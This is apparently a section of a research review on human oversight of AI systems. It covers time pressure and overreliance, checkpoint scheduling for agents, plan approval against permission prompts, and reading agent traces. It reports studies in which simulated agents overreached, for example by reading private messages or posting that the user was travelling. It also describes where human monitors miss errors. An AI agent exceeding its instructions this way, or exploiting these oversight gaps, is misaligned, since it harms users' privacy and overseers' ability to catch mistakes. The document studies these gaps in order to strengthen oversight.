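Few of the experiments have put people under time pressure, but people who check AI output at work often have a queue to clear. Pacing can mean how long a person has to decide, when the AI's output appears or how often an agent pauses for a check. A designer can change each of these independently.

### How long people have to decide

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had 47 crowdworkers predict whether students would pass or fail a class. People practised on 15 students, were told that the AI was 85% accurate, and then judged 36 more with the AI's prediction on the screen from the start. The researchers had reversed eight correct predictions to create errors that people knew enough to catch. Each person had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, depending on the block.

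Overreliance on the planted errors was 52% when people had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25. They disagreed with only about 10% of the other predictions however long they had, so extra time didn't make them more suspicious in general. A quarter of those other predictions were also wrong, so extra time didn't help people with errors they couldn't recognise either. The evidence for the trend is weak (the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per second). People also couldn't move on until the time ran out, so the longer deadline was also a forced pause.

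Rastogi and colleagues tested whether it helps to spend scarce time on the predictions the AI is least sure about. Of 479 new participants, some had about 18 seconds for every student, and others had either 10 or 25 seconds, chosen at random. Two more groups had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, and one of these groups was also shown which it was.

Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in all four groups. When the AI was wrong with low confidence, people who had the extra time but no confidence label were right 37.5% of the time, hardly better than the 36% in the groups with constant or random times. People who also saw the label were right 43.8% of the time. No group saw the label without the extra time, so the label may explain most of this improvement. People who worked without the AI, also with 25 seconds, were right on 61.8% of the same cases.

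Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) studied deadlines more directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. In their main experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for fictional aliens by applying written rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the participants saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one that counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. The second clock turned red at zero, but participants could keep working on that alien.

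| AI's answer appears | Clocks | Time per alien | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the person answers | No | 76 s | 77% | 41% |
| Before the person answers | Yes | 41 s | 74% | 59% |
| After the person answers | No | 79 s | 79% | 36% |
| After the person answers | Yes | 55 s | 76% | 44% |
| Never | No | 86 s | 66% | – |
| Never | Yes | 44 s | 51% | – |

When the AI's answer came first, the clocks raised overreliance by 18 points but barely changed accuracy. Overreliance here includes accepting an inferior medicine, which earns half a point in the accuracy score.

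In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the same researchers switched the clocks on and off every five minutes and found no significant rise in overreliance. People who had worked against the clock kept working quickly after it disappeared. Relaxing a deadline may therefore not restore careful checking, at least not immediately.

### When the AI's output appears

Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation overrelied on it less (44% against 59%) but took 14 seconds longer per alien. At those speeds, a person who sees the AI's answer first gets through about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, scores about 22 points and accepts about seven flawed recommendations, compared with about 22 aliens, 17 points and four flawed recommendations for a person who answers first. Which order is better depends on whether it matters more to get through many cases or to avoid errors.

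A deadline can also make people rely less on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before seeing the AI's answer. They usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, connect this with Rastogi's result by saying that hurried people stay close to whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own.

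The evidence from experts is limited. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. A timer increased their reliance on the AI. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 emergency clinicians 12 timed cases. Any AI recommendation came at the end, when many clinicians had already formed a view. Clinicians decided correctly more often with summarised information and a recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. They did not do significantly better than with the summary alone.

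In longer tasks, the best time to provide AI help depends on the deadline. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people read seven documents about a polluted water supply and write an essay on whether the town should accept the polluter's offer. Some had a chatbot for the first third of the session, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all.

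With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot early scored 3.8 on average and people who had it late scored 1.9. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, with the early group averaging 4.5 and the late group 5.8. The reversal was statistically clear overall, although the 30-minute difference alone was not significant. The chatbot was generally accurate, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people catch its errors. But it also measured how well people judged the trustworthiness of the documents, which is relevant if checking an AI means judging its sources. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout judged this correctly 34% of the time, compared with 44% for people without it.

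Designers can also add a pause. Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second wait came before the AI's suggestion. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested 10-second pauses either before or after the AI's advice while people answered science questions. When people reported high trust in the AI, the interface showed its answer and made them wait before deciding, which reduced overreliance. When they reported low trust, the interface displayed a message that the AI was thinking, then showed the answer. This did not reduce underreliance. The two pauses addressed opposite problems, so the experiment doesn't show that a pause after the answer is better in general. A real system would also have to estimate how much a person trusts it, and the study's best estimate from people's behaviour correlated only moderately (0.51) with the trust they reported.

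A pause before an answer may make people think better of it. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, delayed a chatbot's replies to 240 people by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer, but used the chatbot in much the same way. Many took the longer delays as a sign of deliberation. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found no sign that longer waits improved users' votes on answers they watched being written, and long waits made users less likely to keep asking questions. Neither study measured whether people caught more errors.

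### How often people check an agent

An agent may take dozens of steps before it finishes, so the designer also has to decide where to stop it for a check. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and filling a shopping cart. People mostly followed the same pattern:

- **Confirmation:** they compared the result with what they had asked for.
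- **Diagnosis:** if it looked wrong, they went back through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
- **Correction:** they told the agent how to fix it.
- **Redo:** the agent repeated the work from that step onwards.

Frequent checks cost more confirmation time. Infrequent checks mean more steps to search and more work to redo. The researchers' model finds the spacing with the lowest expected total. If every step has the same costs and the same chance of success, the expected time from a verified step i, with the next check after step j, is

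T(i, j) = C + p^(j−i) × V(j) + sum over m from i+1 to j of p^(m−i−1) × (1 − p) × [D × (m − i) + F + R × (j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

Here p is the chance that the agent gets a step right, and m is the step where the agent makes its first error. C is the time to confirm a result, D the time to inspect one step, F the time to explain a correction, and R the time the agent needs to redo one step. V(k) is the lowest expected time from step k to the end, and is zero after the last step. The first two terms cover a check that finds nothing wrong. The sum covers each step where the first error might be. A computer solves the equation backwards from the last step. In the full model, every value can differ from step to step.

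Suppose an agent is doing a ten-step task and gets each step right 90% of the time. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing one takes 10. Zhou and colleagues used nearly the same values in one of their simulations. If the agent goes wrong at step 3 and the only check is at the end, the person spends 10 seconds confirming and 9 inspecting three steps, and the agent spends 80 redoing eight steps, for a total of 99 seconds. With a check after step 4, the agent redoes only two steps and the total is 39 seconds.

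The agent completes all ten steps without an error only 35% of the time, and a corrected step can fail again. Averaging over everything that can happen, and keeping the checks in the same places after a correction, gives these times in seconds:

| Checks | Confirming | Diagnosing | Redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 111 | 3 | 11 | 126 |
| After every second step | 61 | 5 | 17 | 83 |
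| After steps 4, 7 and 10 | 41 | 7 | 24 | 72 |
| After steps 5 and 10 | 31 | 9 | 33 | 73 |
| At the end only | 21 | 14 | 61 | 96 |

The table leaves out the 100 seconds of the agent's first run and the time spent explaining corrections, because both are the same on average for every schedule. Three checks take the least time, but two take only a second longer. Checking after every step is slowest, because the person spends almost two minutes confirming work that is usually right.

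In a study of 48 people from a university, Zhou and colleagues compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end of each task. Everyone supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. They did each kind of task under both schedules. Every trial contained one planted error, except for an extra trial that had none.

Intermediate checks reduced average completion time from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.54%, compared with one check at the end. They reduced it by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by about 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred one check at the end and two had no preference.

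These results show that a few well-spaced checks can work better than one at the end. They don't show that people need this model to place the checks, because the study had no group with evenly spaced checks. In the researchers' simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best schedule that placed about the same number of checks at random. Getting the number of checks roughly right seems to matter more than their exact positions.

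### What the model assumes about checking

The model minimises time, so it counts an error only as work to redo. That is reasonable for an item missing from a shopping cart but wrong for an email sent to the wrong person or a deleted file, where the check has to come before the action even if it slows the task down. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

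The problem of checks coming too late gets worse as agents improve. In a simulated 16-step task, the model included only one check, at the end, once the agent got 99% of steps right. Such an agent would still make at least one error in about 15% of tasks, and a check at step 16 would come too late to prevent damage done at step 5.

The model also assumes that a check always reveals whether the work is wrong, and that the person then finds the first error. In the researchers' first study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they noticed that the result was wrong but couldn't find the original mistake, partly because they had expected the agent to correct itself. The larger study reports how long people took and what they preferred, but not how often they caught errors. Most participants said that intermediate checks reduced errors, but this is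 only their impression.

Suppose instead that a check catches an existing error 70% of the time. If people review only the steps since the last check, each error gets one chance of being caught, and 30% of errors get through however many checks there are. If they review all the work so far at each check, an early error gets several chances. The table is for a single error that is equally likely to occur at any of the ten steps. In the last column, people tire quickly, so each check's catch rate is three quarters of the previous one's (70%, 53%, 39% and so on).

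| Number of checks | Errors missed, new steps only | Errors missed, all work so far | Errors missed, all work so far, tiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 31% |
| 3 | 30% | 13% | 30% |
| 5 | 30% | 9% | 37% |
| 10 | 30% | 4% | 50% |

If a missed error wastes ten minutes, adding that time to the times in the earlier table makes five checks the best of these schedules instead of three, as long as people review everything at each check and don't tire. If they do tire, or look only at new steps, three checks remain best. These figures are rough because the times assume perfect checks and leave out the extra time needed to review everything. The middle column is also optimistic because it assumes each check is an independent chance to catch an error. Someone who has misunderstood what the agent was supposed to do will probably misunderstand it again at the next check.

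Zhou and colleagues' participants probably came closer to looking only at new steps. Each confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checks, which the researchers attribute to people having to consider only the most recent steps. But people who look only at new steps lose the second chance to catch an error. In the model, a missed error then counts as verified work, so if something looks wrong later, the person starts searching after the step that caused it.

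The rate of tiring in the example is invented, and people would normally tire over a day of checks, not within one ten-step task. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this longer run with a reviewer who approves or rejects an agent's actions and becomes less reliable after too many requests. Sending more actions for review made the outcome safer up to a point and less safe beyond it. The simulation assumes the fatigue that produces this result, so it can't be used to locate the turning point for real people, although measurements of people answering many permission prompts give some indication. It does show why the spacing of checks in one task can't be chosen in isolation, since a schedule that is ideal for a single task may overload someone who supervises fifty.

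## Approving an agent's plan or its individual steps

Before an agent starts, the person supervising it can read the steps it intends to take and accept, edit or reject them, which is called plan approval. While the agent works, permission prompts let the person allow or deny individual actions just before the agent takes them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends both for agents that operate websites and programs through the screen, with prompts for actions that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope.

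A plan is easy to correct because the agent hasn't done anything yet, but it can't cover what the agent will only discover along the way, such as a misleading web page. A prompt to approve a single step shows the details of that action, but people may judge it without thinking about the rest of the task.

Involving a person seems to help agents finish their work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems (Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI) in which agents did better with a person involved than alone. These results don't show that people catch the agents' errors, because people also contribute preferences and knowledge that the agents lack.

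### Six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested user involvement in an agent's plan separately from involvement in its individual steps. In the study, 248 crowdworkers supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks. The agent, which ran on a version of GPT-3.5 (2022), wrote a numbered plan with sub-steps, then turned each main step into a single action, such as a bank transfer.

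About half of the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan, while the rest had to use it as it was. Separately, about half approved each action before the agent took it, and could also give the agent feedback or choose the action themselves. For everyone else, the agent ran without stopping. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people. All participants earned a small bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

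The table shows how often the agent completed each task correctly.

| Task | Fault | No involvement | Approving steps | Editing the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Plan puts both trades in one main step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Paying a credit card | Plan omits looking up the full card number | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Booking a TV repair | Plan has an unnecessary last step | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
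| Setting alarms | None | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Booking flights | None | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Plan is sound, but the agent tends to pick the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The differences between the averages were not significant, even though 114 of the 124 people who approved steps intervened at least once. Together they replaced the agent's action with their own 445 times.

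Editing the plan and approving steps fixed different errors. Only editing could fix the currency trades, because the agent never proposed the second trade and people approving its actions couldn't add one. On the Japan trip, the plan was correct, but the agent then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Approving steps significantly raised the success rate on that task, from about 5% to 22%, but most people who checked every step still ended up with the wrong trip.

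Even when the final plan was of the highest quality, the agent failed about a third of the time, mostly because it filled in a detail wrongly or couldn't produce a valid action.

### Why the faulty plans looked right

At the planning stage, people said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the three faulty ones and 87% trusted the three sound ones, a sensitivity of zero. Being able to edit the plans didn't help. In all four groups, people's trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, the same as if they had trusted every plan.

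The faulty plans were also for the three tasks that people in a small pilot had rated as riskier, such as moving money. The higher risk might have made participants more careful, but evidently not careful enough.

These trust figures need some caution, because He and colleagues count trust as justified only if the plan was of the highest quality, regardless of what the agent then did. They write that the agent can't complete the credit card task properly without the missing step, yet they also count 78% of the runs without human involvement as correct. People who trusted that plan were therefore usually right about the outcome, even though their trust counts as unjustified. Conversely, about 81% of people who couldn't edit plans trusted the one for the Japan trip. This counts as good judgement on their measure, even though the agent usually got the trip wrong.

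The currency task is a clearer case of misplaced trust. The plan listed buying euros and selling dollars as sub-steps of one main step, but this agent took only one action per main step, so it would skip one of the trades. Comparing the plan with the request would not have revealed the fault, because both trades were listed. The tutorial had explained the rule, but participants had to apply it themselves to spot the problem. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

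Among people who couldn't edit the currency plan, 84% trusted the plan and 54% trusted the agent's result, which was always wrong. People were apparently much better at noticing a missing trade in the agent's actions than at predicting it from the plan, but once the agent had acted, it was too late to change the plan.

He et al. suggest showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step of its plan. In the currency task, people would have seen a single purchase beside a step that described two trades. This should make the error easier to find, but the experiment didn't test it.

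The rule of one action per step was specific to this agent, and a newer one would probably make both trades. But a person reading any agent's plan still has to guess how the agent will carry it out. Ghosh and colleagues tested questions about a plan's assumptions, which might help with that guess, but their evidence was inconclusive.

### When editing makes a good plan worse

Editing lowered the average quality of the plans slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. It improved the currency plan but made the TV repair plan and all three sound plans worse.

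Letting people edit the plan did the most damage in the alarm task. The user wanted an alarm at 7:30 a.m. every weekday except Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 p.m. The agent's plan was correct. The agent succeeded 92% of the time when people could not edit the plan, but only about 79% of the time when they could.

Deletions may explain much of this. People deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Deleting a step also removed its sub-steps, which held the times, dates and account numbers that the agent needed. To someone who doesn't know this, a long plan looks like it needs trimming. One participant complained that the plans were far too detailed, and others asked for an undo button.

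Whether editing is worthwhile depends on how often the original plan is faulty. If f is the share of plans with a fault, r the chance that editing turns a failure into a success, and s the chance that editing a sound plan turns a success into a failure, then editing helps only when

f × r > (1 − f) × s

Editing lowered the success rate by about 6 percentage points across the three tasks with sound plans, and raised it by about 12 in the currency task, where the plan had a fixable fault. At those rates, letting everyone edit would improve overall success only if more than about a third of plans had a fault that was as easy to fix. This estimate is rough because it rests on a handful of tasks, but it implies that routine editing becomes less useful as agents write better plans, unless people also get better at leaving good plans alone.

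He et al. conclude that involving people during execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning. The evidence is thin, since approving steps significantly improved success only on the Japan trip. Both kinds of involvement increased people's workload, and people who edited plans were also less confident in them.

### Preventing a problem and stopping one

Success rates reflect both how often an agent does something wrong and how often the person stops it, which a designer may want to know separately. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. In their study, 48 participants supervised agents on live websites. The study compared four oversight strategies, which differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved.

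The agent took problematic actions less often with plan-based strategies, but people's success at stopping such actions once they were visible did not improve as much. The choice among the four strategies had a more reliable effect on people's exposure to problems than on their ability to correct them. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

The two outcomes combine simply:

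problems that get through = problems that occur × (1 − share that the person stops)

Reviewing an agent's plan can prevent some problems without making the person more vigilant. For example, they might remove a risky step or tell the agent in advance which option they prefer. If the agent still goes wrong later, having approved the plan doesn't necessarily help them notice.

The share of problems that people stop is also harder to compare between interfaces, because it covers only cases where a problem surfaced. Even if an experimenter assigns people to interfaces at random, the problems that remain under one interface may be harder to spot than those under another. Suppose people always stop 80% of obvious problems and 20% of subtle ones, and that approving a plan first prevents mostly obvious ones. These invented figures are for 100 tasks:

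| | Watching only | Approving a plan first |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious problems that occur | 30 | 10 |
| Subtle problems that occur | 30 | 25 |
| Problems the person stops | 30 of 60 (50%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Problems that get through | 30 | 22 |

People in the second column stop a smaller share of problems, even though they are just as good at spotting each kind and fewer problems get through. If plans mostly prevented subtle problems, the share would be larger instead. Preventing most problems also leaves fewer cases for estimating how well people stop the rest. Chen and colleagues' weaker result for intervention is therefore compatible with plans having no effect on people's vigilance, but it doesn't prove this.

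Prevention is most valuable when an action is hard to undo, while intervention is the only protection against problems that nobody foresaw when they approved the plan.

### Watching an agent without seeing the problem

Chen and colleagues also found that, besides having the controls to intervene, people had to recognise, while the agent was working, when a risky moment called for their judgement.

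An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), shows how people can miss such moments. It used web pages with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a data-sharing box that is already ticked. Participants did some tasks themselves and supervised an agent on others. The researchers simulated the supervision with recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web agent. Participants could pause the recording, approve the agent's actions by letting it play, or object by skipping ahead.

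People avoided 10 of the 16 kinds of dark pattern more often when supervising the agent than when working alone, two less often, and four equally often. (The paper's text reports 14 improvements, but its table shows only 10.) The largest gain was for harmful default settings, which people avoided 33% of the time alone and 80% when supervising. Each rate seems to come from only about a dozen people, so the rates are imprecise.

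People reported noticing fewer dark patterns when supervising the agent than when working alone. They often avoided a dark pattern because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Supervising may therefore have made them more willing to stop the agent (a lower threshold, in signal detection terms) rather than better at recognising manipulation.

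Otherwise, participants mostly accepted what the agent did. Several looked only at the product it had selected and missed manipulation elsewhere on the page. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. Eight described switching between its written plan and its on-screen actions, and often missing actions as a result.

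People almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order. The prompt made it obvious that they had a decision to make, whereas a dark pattern on an ordinary-looking page with no prompt did not. This fits Chen and colleagues' point about recognising risky moments, and suggests that a prompt is most useful where the action itself looks harmless.

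### Rules set before the agent starts

Designers could try to combine the advantages of planning and prompts by having people set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions on a day that included a trip to the airport. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had requested (overreach), such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

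One group allowed or denied every action. A second group decided only on actions that an AI model had flagged beforehand. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when prompted | Overreach that ran | Time, including setting rules |
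|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40% | 40% | 142 s |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 46% | 46% | 120 s |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 60% | 129 s |

People who set rules let through the most overreach, about 20 percentage points more than people who approved every action. That difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between setting rules and automated review did not. Setting rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time. All three groups reported similarly high levels of control.

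The rules prevented so little mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to prompts, and people approved 133 of them. Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked only overreach, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. People didn't know what would come up that day, and "ask" must have seemed like the cautious choice.

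It is less clear why this group approved so many of the prompts. Part of the reason may be that people who chose "never" saw fewer prompts, so the more permissive people answered the rest. That can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all the group's overreach actions ran, counting the automatically blocked ones in the total. Having fewer prompts to answer doesn't explain it either, because people with automated review had about as few. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risks, but the experiment didn't test this.

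Yan also recruited some participants later and put them all in the rules group, so the assignment was only partly random. In the original random sample, which had 16 people with rules, the gap was similar or larger. Nothing real was at stake, and users might welcome some of the overreach, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved. The approval rates therefore show how often people let an agent exceed its instructions, but not how often doing so would cause harm.

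When people decided on every action, they could tell required actions from overreach fairly well. They allowed 94% of required actions and 40% of overreaching ones, a sensitivity of about 1.8. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, so people could compare it with what the user had requested.

The AI reviewer was even better at finding overreach. It flagged all seven overreach actions and three required ones, and people then approved 46% of the overreach. Blocking everything it flagged would have stopped all seven, but also the three required actions.

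## Reading the record of what an agent did

People who give an agent a task often don't stay to watch it work. In a study of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates websites through a browser, eight of 12 participants said they would rather do something else while it ran and check the result afterward. By then they can no longer approve a plan or an action, and they have only the agent's answer and its trace, the record of its steps, reasons and screenshots.

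In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, published in February 2026, Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research report three studies of how well people use the record of what an agent did. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

### What people miss in a full trace

One side of the Magentic-UI screen lists the steps of the agent's plan and, under each step, every action the agent took and why. Users can collapse a step into a short summary. The other side shows the browser live while the agent works, and stores screenshots that users can open from the matching line of text. When the agent finishes, it adds an answer and a summary of its process.

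In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the plan, take over the browser or try again. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to add a pizza to an online cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. These figures aren't overreliance rates, because participants may have fixed other errors along the way. In the failed pizza attempt, the log listed three items as added and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

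The aquarium task shows how an error can go unnoticed even when the trace is accurate. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned four visits in a year:

saving = 4 × (one day's tickets for the family) − (annual passes)

In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price, so it estimated it. Three people noticed, but none got to the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

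Small mistakes in the ticket price matter because the formula multiplies them by four. If the family was entitled to $5 off each of three tickets (an invented figure), the saving would be $60 too high, even if the agent's arithmetic was correct and every action in the trace happened as described. To find the error, a reader has to identify the agent's assumptions, which the trace doesn't list.

The assumption about residency apparently depended on each website's layout. The agent treated the family as non-residents at the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, but as residents at the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page.

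The researchers counted such default assumptions as correct unless the participant had specified otherwise, so they would have found more wrong results with a stricter count. Some questions had no single right answer. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price.

Eight of the 12 participants focused on the final answer or checked further only if something in it looked wrong. Three had doubts about the agent's process but didn't follow them up. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, then decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

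### Three shorter versions

Most participants found the trace too long or repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays:

- **Flowchart:** boxes showed the agent's main actions and arrows showed their order.
- **Cited summary:** a short text justified the answer, and clicking an underlined phrase opened the screenshots that supported it.
- **Requirements and assumptions:** a checklist showed what had to be true for the answer to be right and whether the agent had done it. Below it was a list of choices the agent had made by itself, such as assuming that a museum membership didn't need to cover guests.

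In the second study, 12 people, eight of whom had also taken part in the first, judged whether the agent's finished answers were right. They could still open the full trace. The agent ran on GPT-4o (2024), and the researchers prepared the displays by hand. Each display came with three questions, two of which the agent had answered wrongly. People could also say they had too little information to decide, which counted as correct for some questions.

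| Display | Wrong answers identified | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 391 s |
| Cited summary | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 525 s |

The list of requirements and assumptions did best, and people who used it didn't reject any right answers, so it hadn't simply made them suspicious. But each display had its own questions, and the flowchart may have had the errors that were hardest to spot. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only six judgements.

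People also spent over two minutes longer per question with the list than with the other displays. They consulted the original trace eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary. Some of the list's advantage may therefore have come from the extra reading.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

When they accepted a wrong answer, six of the 12 people explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

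People can spot a missing step by comparing the agent's steps with their own. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the question required. But this comparison can't show that the agent took a sensible step and then misread the page. The flowchart probably made people more likely to overlook such misreadings, because it emphasised the order of the steps and left out most of the details.

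A reasonable process is good evidence only if wrong answers seldom come from one. Suppose that the process looks reasonable for 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the answer is right = previous odds × (95 ÷ 90)

Someone who started at 50% should then be only about 51% sure. These percentages are invented, but in He and colleagues' experiment on everyday tasks, people trusted faulty plans as often as sound ones.

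Taking the process away also left some people who used the list or the cited summary unable to tell how the pieces of information fitted together. One said that with the list, the context was "very torn apart". Seeing the steps in order helps people check them, because an early mistake can spoil everything that depends on it. A participant who normally looked for such mistakes found this hard with the cited summary, which could present the steps in a different order.

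People seemed to recognise that they needed the detail, though they disliked reading it. On average, they ranked the full trace last for overall preference, but the eight who were also asked which display would best help them check an answer ranked it first.

### Linking the list to the trace

For the third study, the researchers combined the full trace with the list. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking the icons beside a requirement or assumption took people to the relevant action and screenshot, with the important parts highlighted. The interface also had a short summary with citations and links to the websites.

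Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong, and this time the researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces. The agent ran on GPT-5 (2025). Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples:

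g = (difference between the averages ÷ standard deviation) × (1 − 3 ÷ (4 × df − 1))

For two separate sets of judgements, the degrees of freedom (df) are the total number of judgements minus two. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 41 seconds less on average with the new interface, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. There were 26 such judgements, so df is 24, the small-sample correction is 0.97 and Hedges' g is about −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

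| Outcome | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The published averages imply that people identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so overreliance was 46% in both cases. Accuracy rose slightly because people rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

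Twelve people are too few to establish that the interface has no effect on error detection. Even if every judgement were independent, 13 catches out of 24 would be compatible with a true detection rate between about 35% and 72%. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 54% to 69% would need about 160 judgements of wrong answers per interface, or 80 people if each judged two wrong answers with each interface.

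The other two results are also uncertain. The interval for time includes zero. The interval for confidence barely excludes it, and the study made several such comparisons. Both results cover only some of the judgements, selected by how people answered. People may have missed different errors with each interface, even though the researchers balanced the tasks.

The green ticks may explain the higher confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly described as met still got a tick, which could make the error look as if it had already been checked. One participant said the ticks made the system seem completely confident.

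People also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One person accepted the results because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. The list was meant to direct attention away from the general process, but people could find it persuasive in the same way.

### Other ways to organise the evidence

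A second experiment, with a different interface, had similar results. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only about three of the 12 steps in an average run mattered for checking the answer. Their interface picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them as working web pages, with the agent's searches and filters restored and the evidence highlighted in red. If the agent looked for flats in the wrong town, the user can change the location on the page and see the correct results.

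Fourteen people checked eight answers, half of them wrong, using either this interface or ordinary source links. They could read the full trace in both cases. When they reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with the new interface and 168 with the links. When the answer they were checking was wrong, they found the correct one 68% of the time with the new interface and 61% with the links. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but average confidence was higher with the new interface, at 6.1 out of 7 compared with 4.8.

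Zhang and colleagues observed that some people mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, without checking whether those actions were correct. The system's choice of pages could also mislead people, because it left out about one in seven of the pages that human reviewers considered relevant.

The claim-by-claim evidence links in *PaperTrail* lowered people's stated trust in the AI. But they didn't significantly change how much people relied on it, possibly because learning the interface took attention away from their work.

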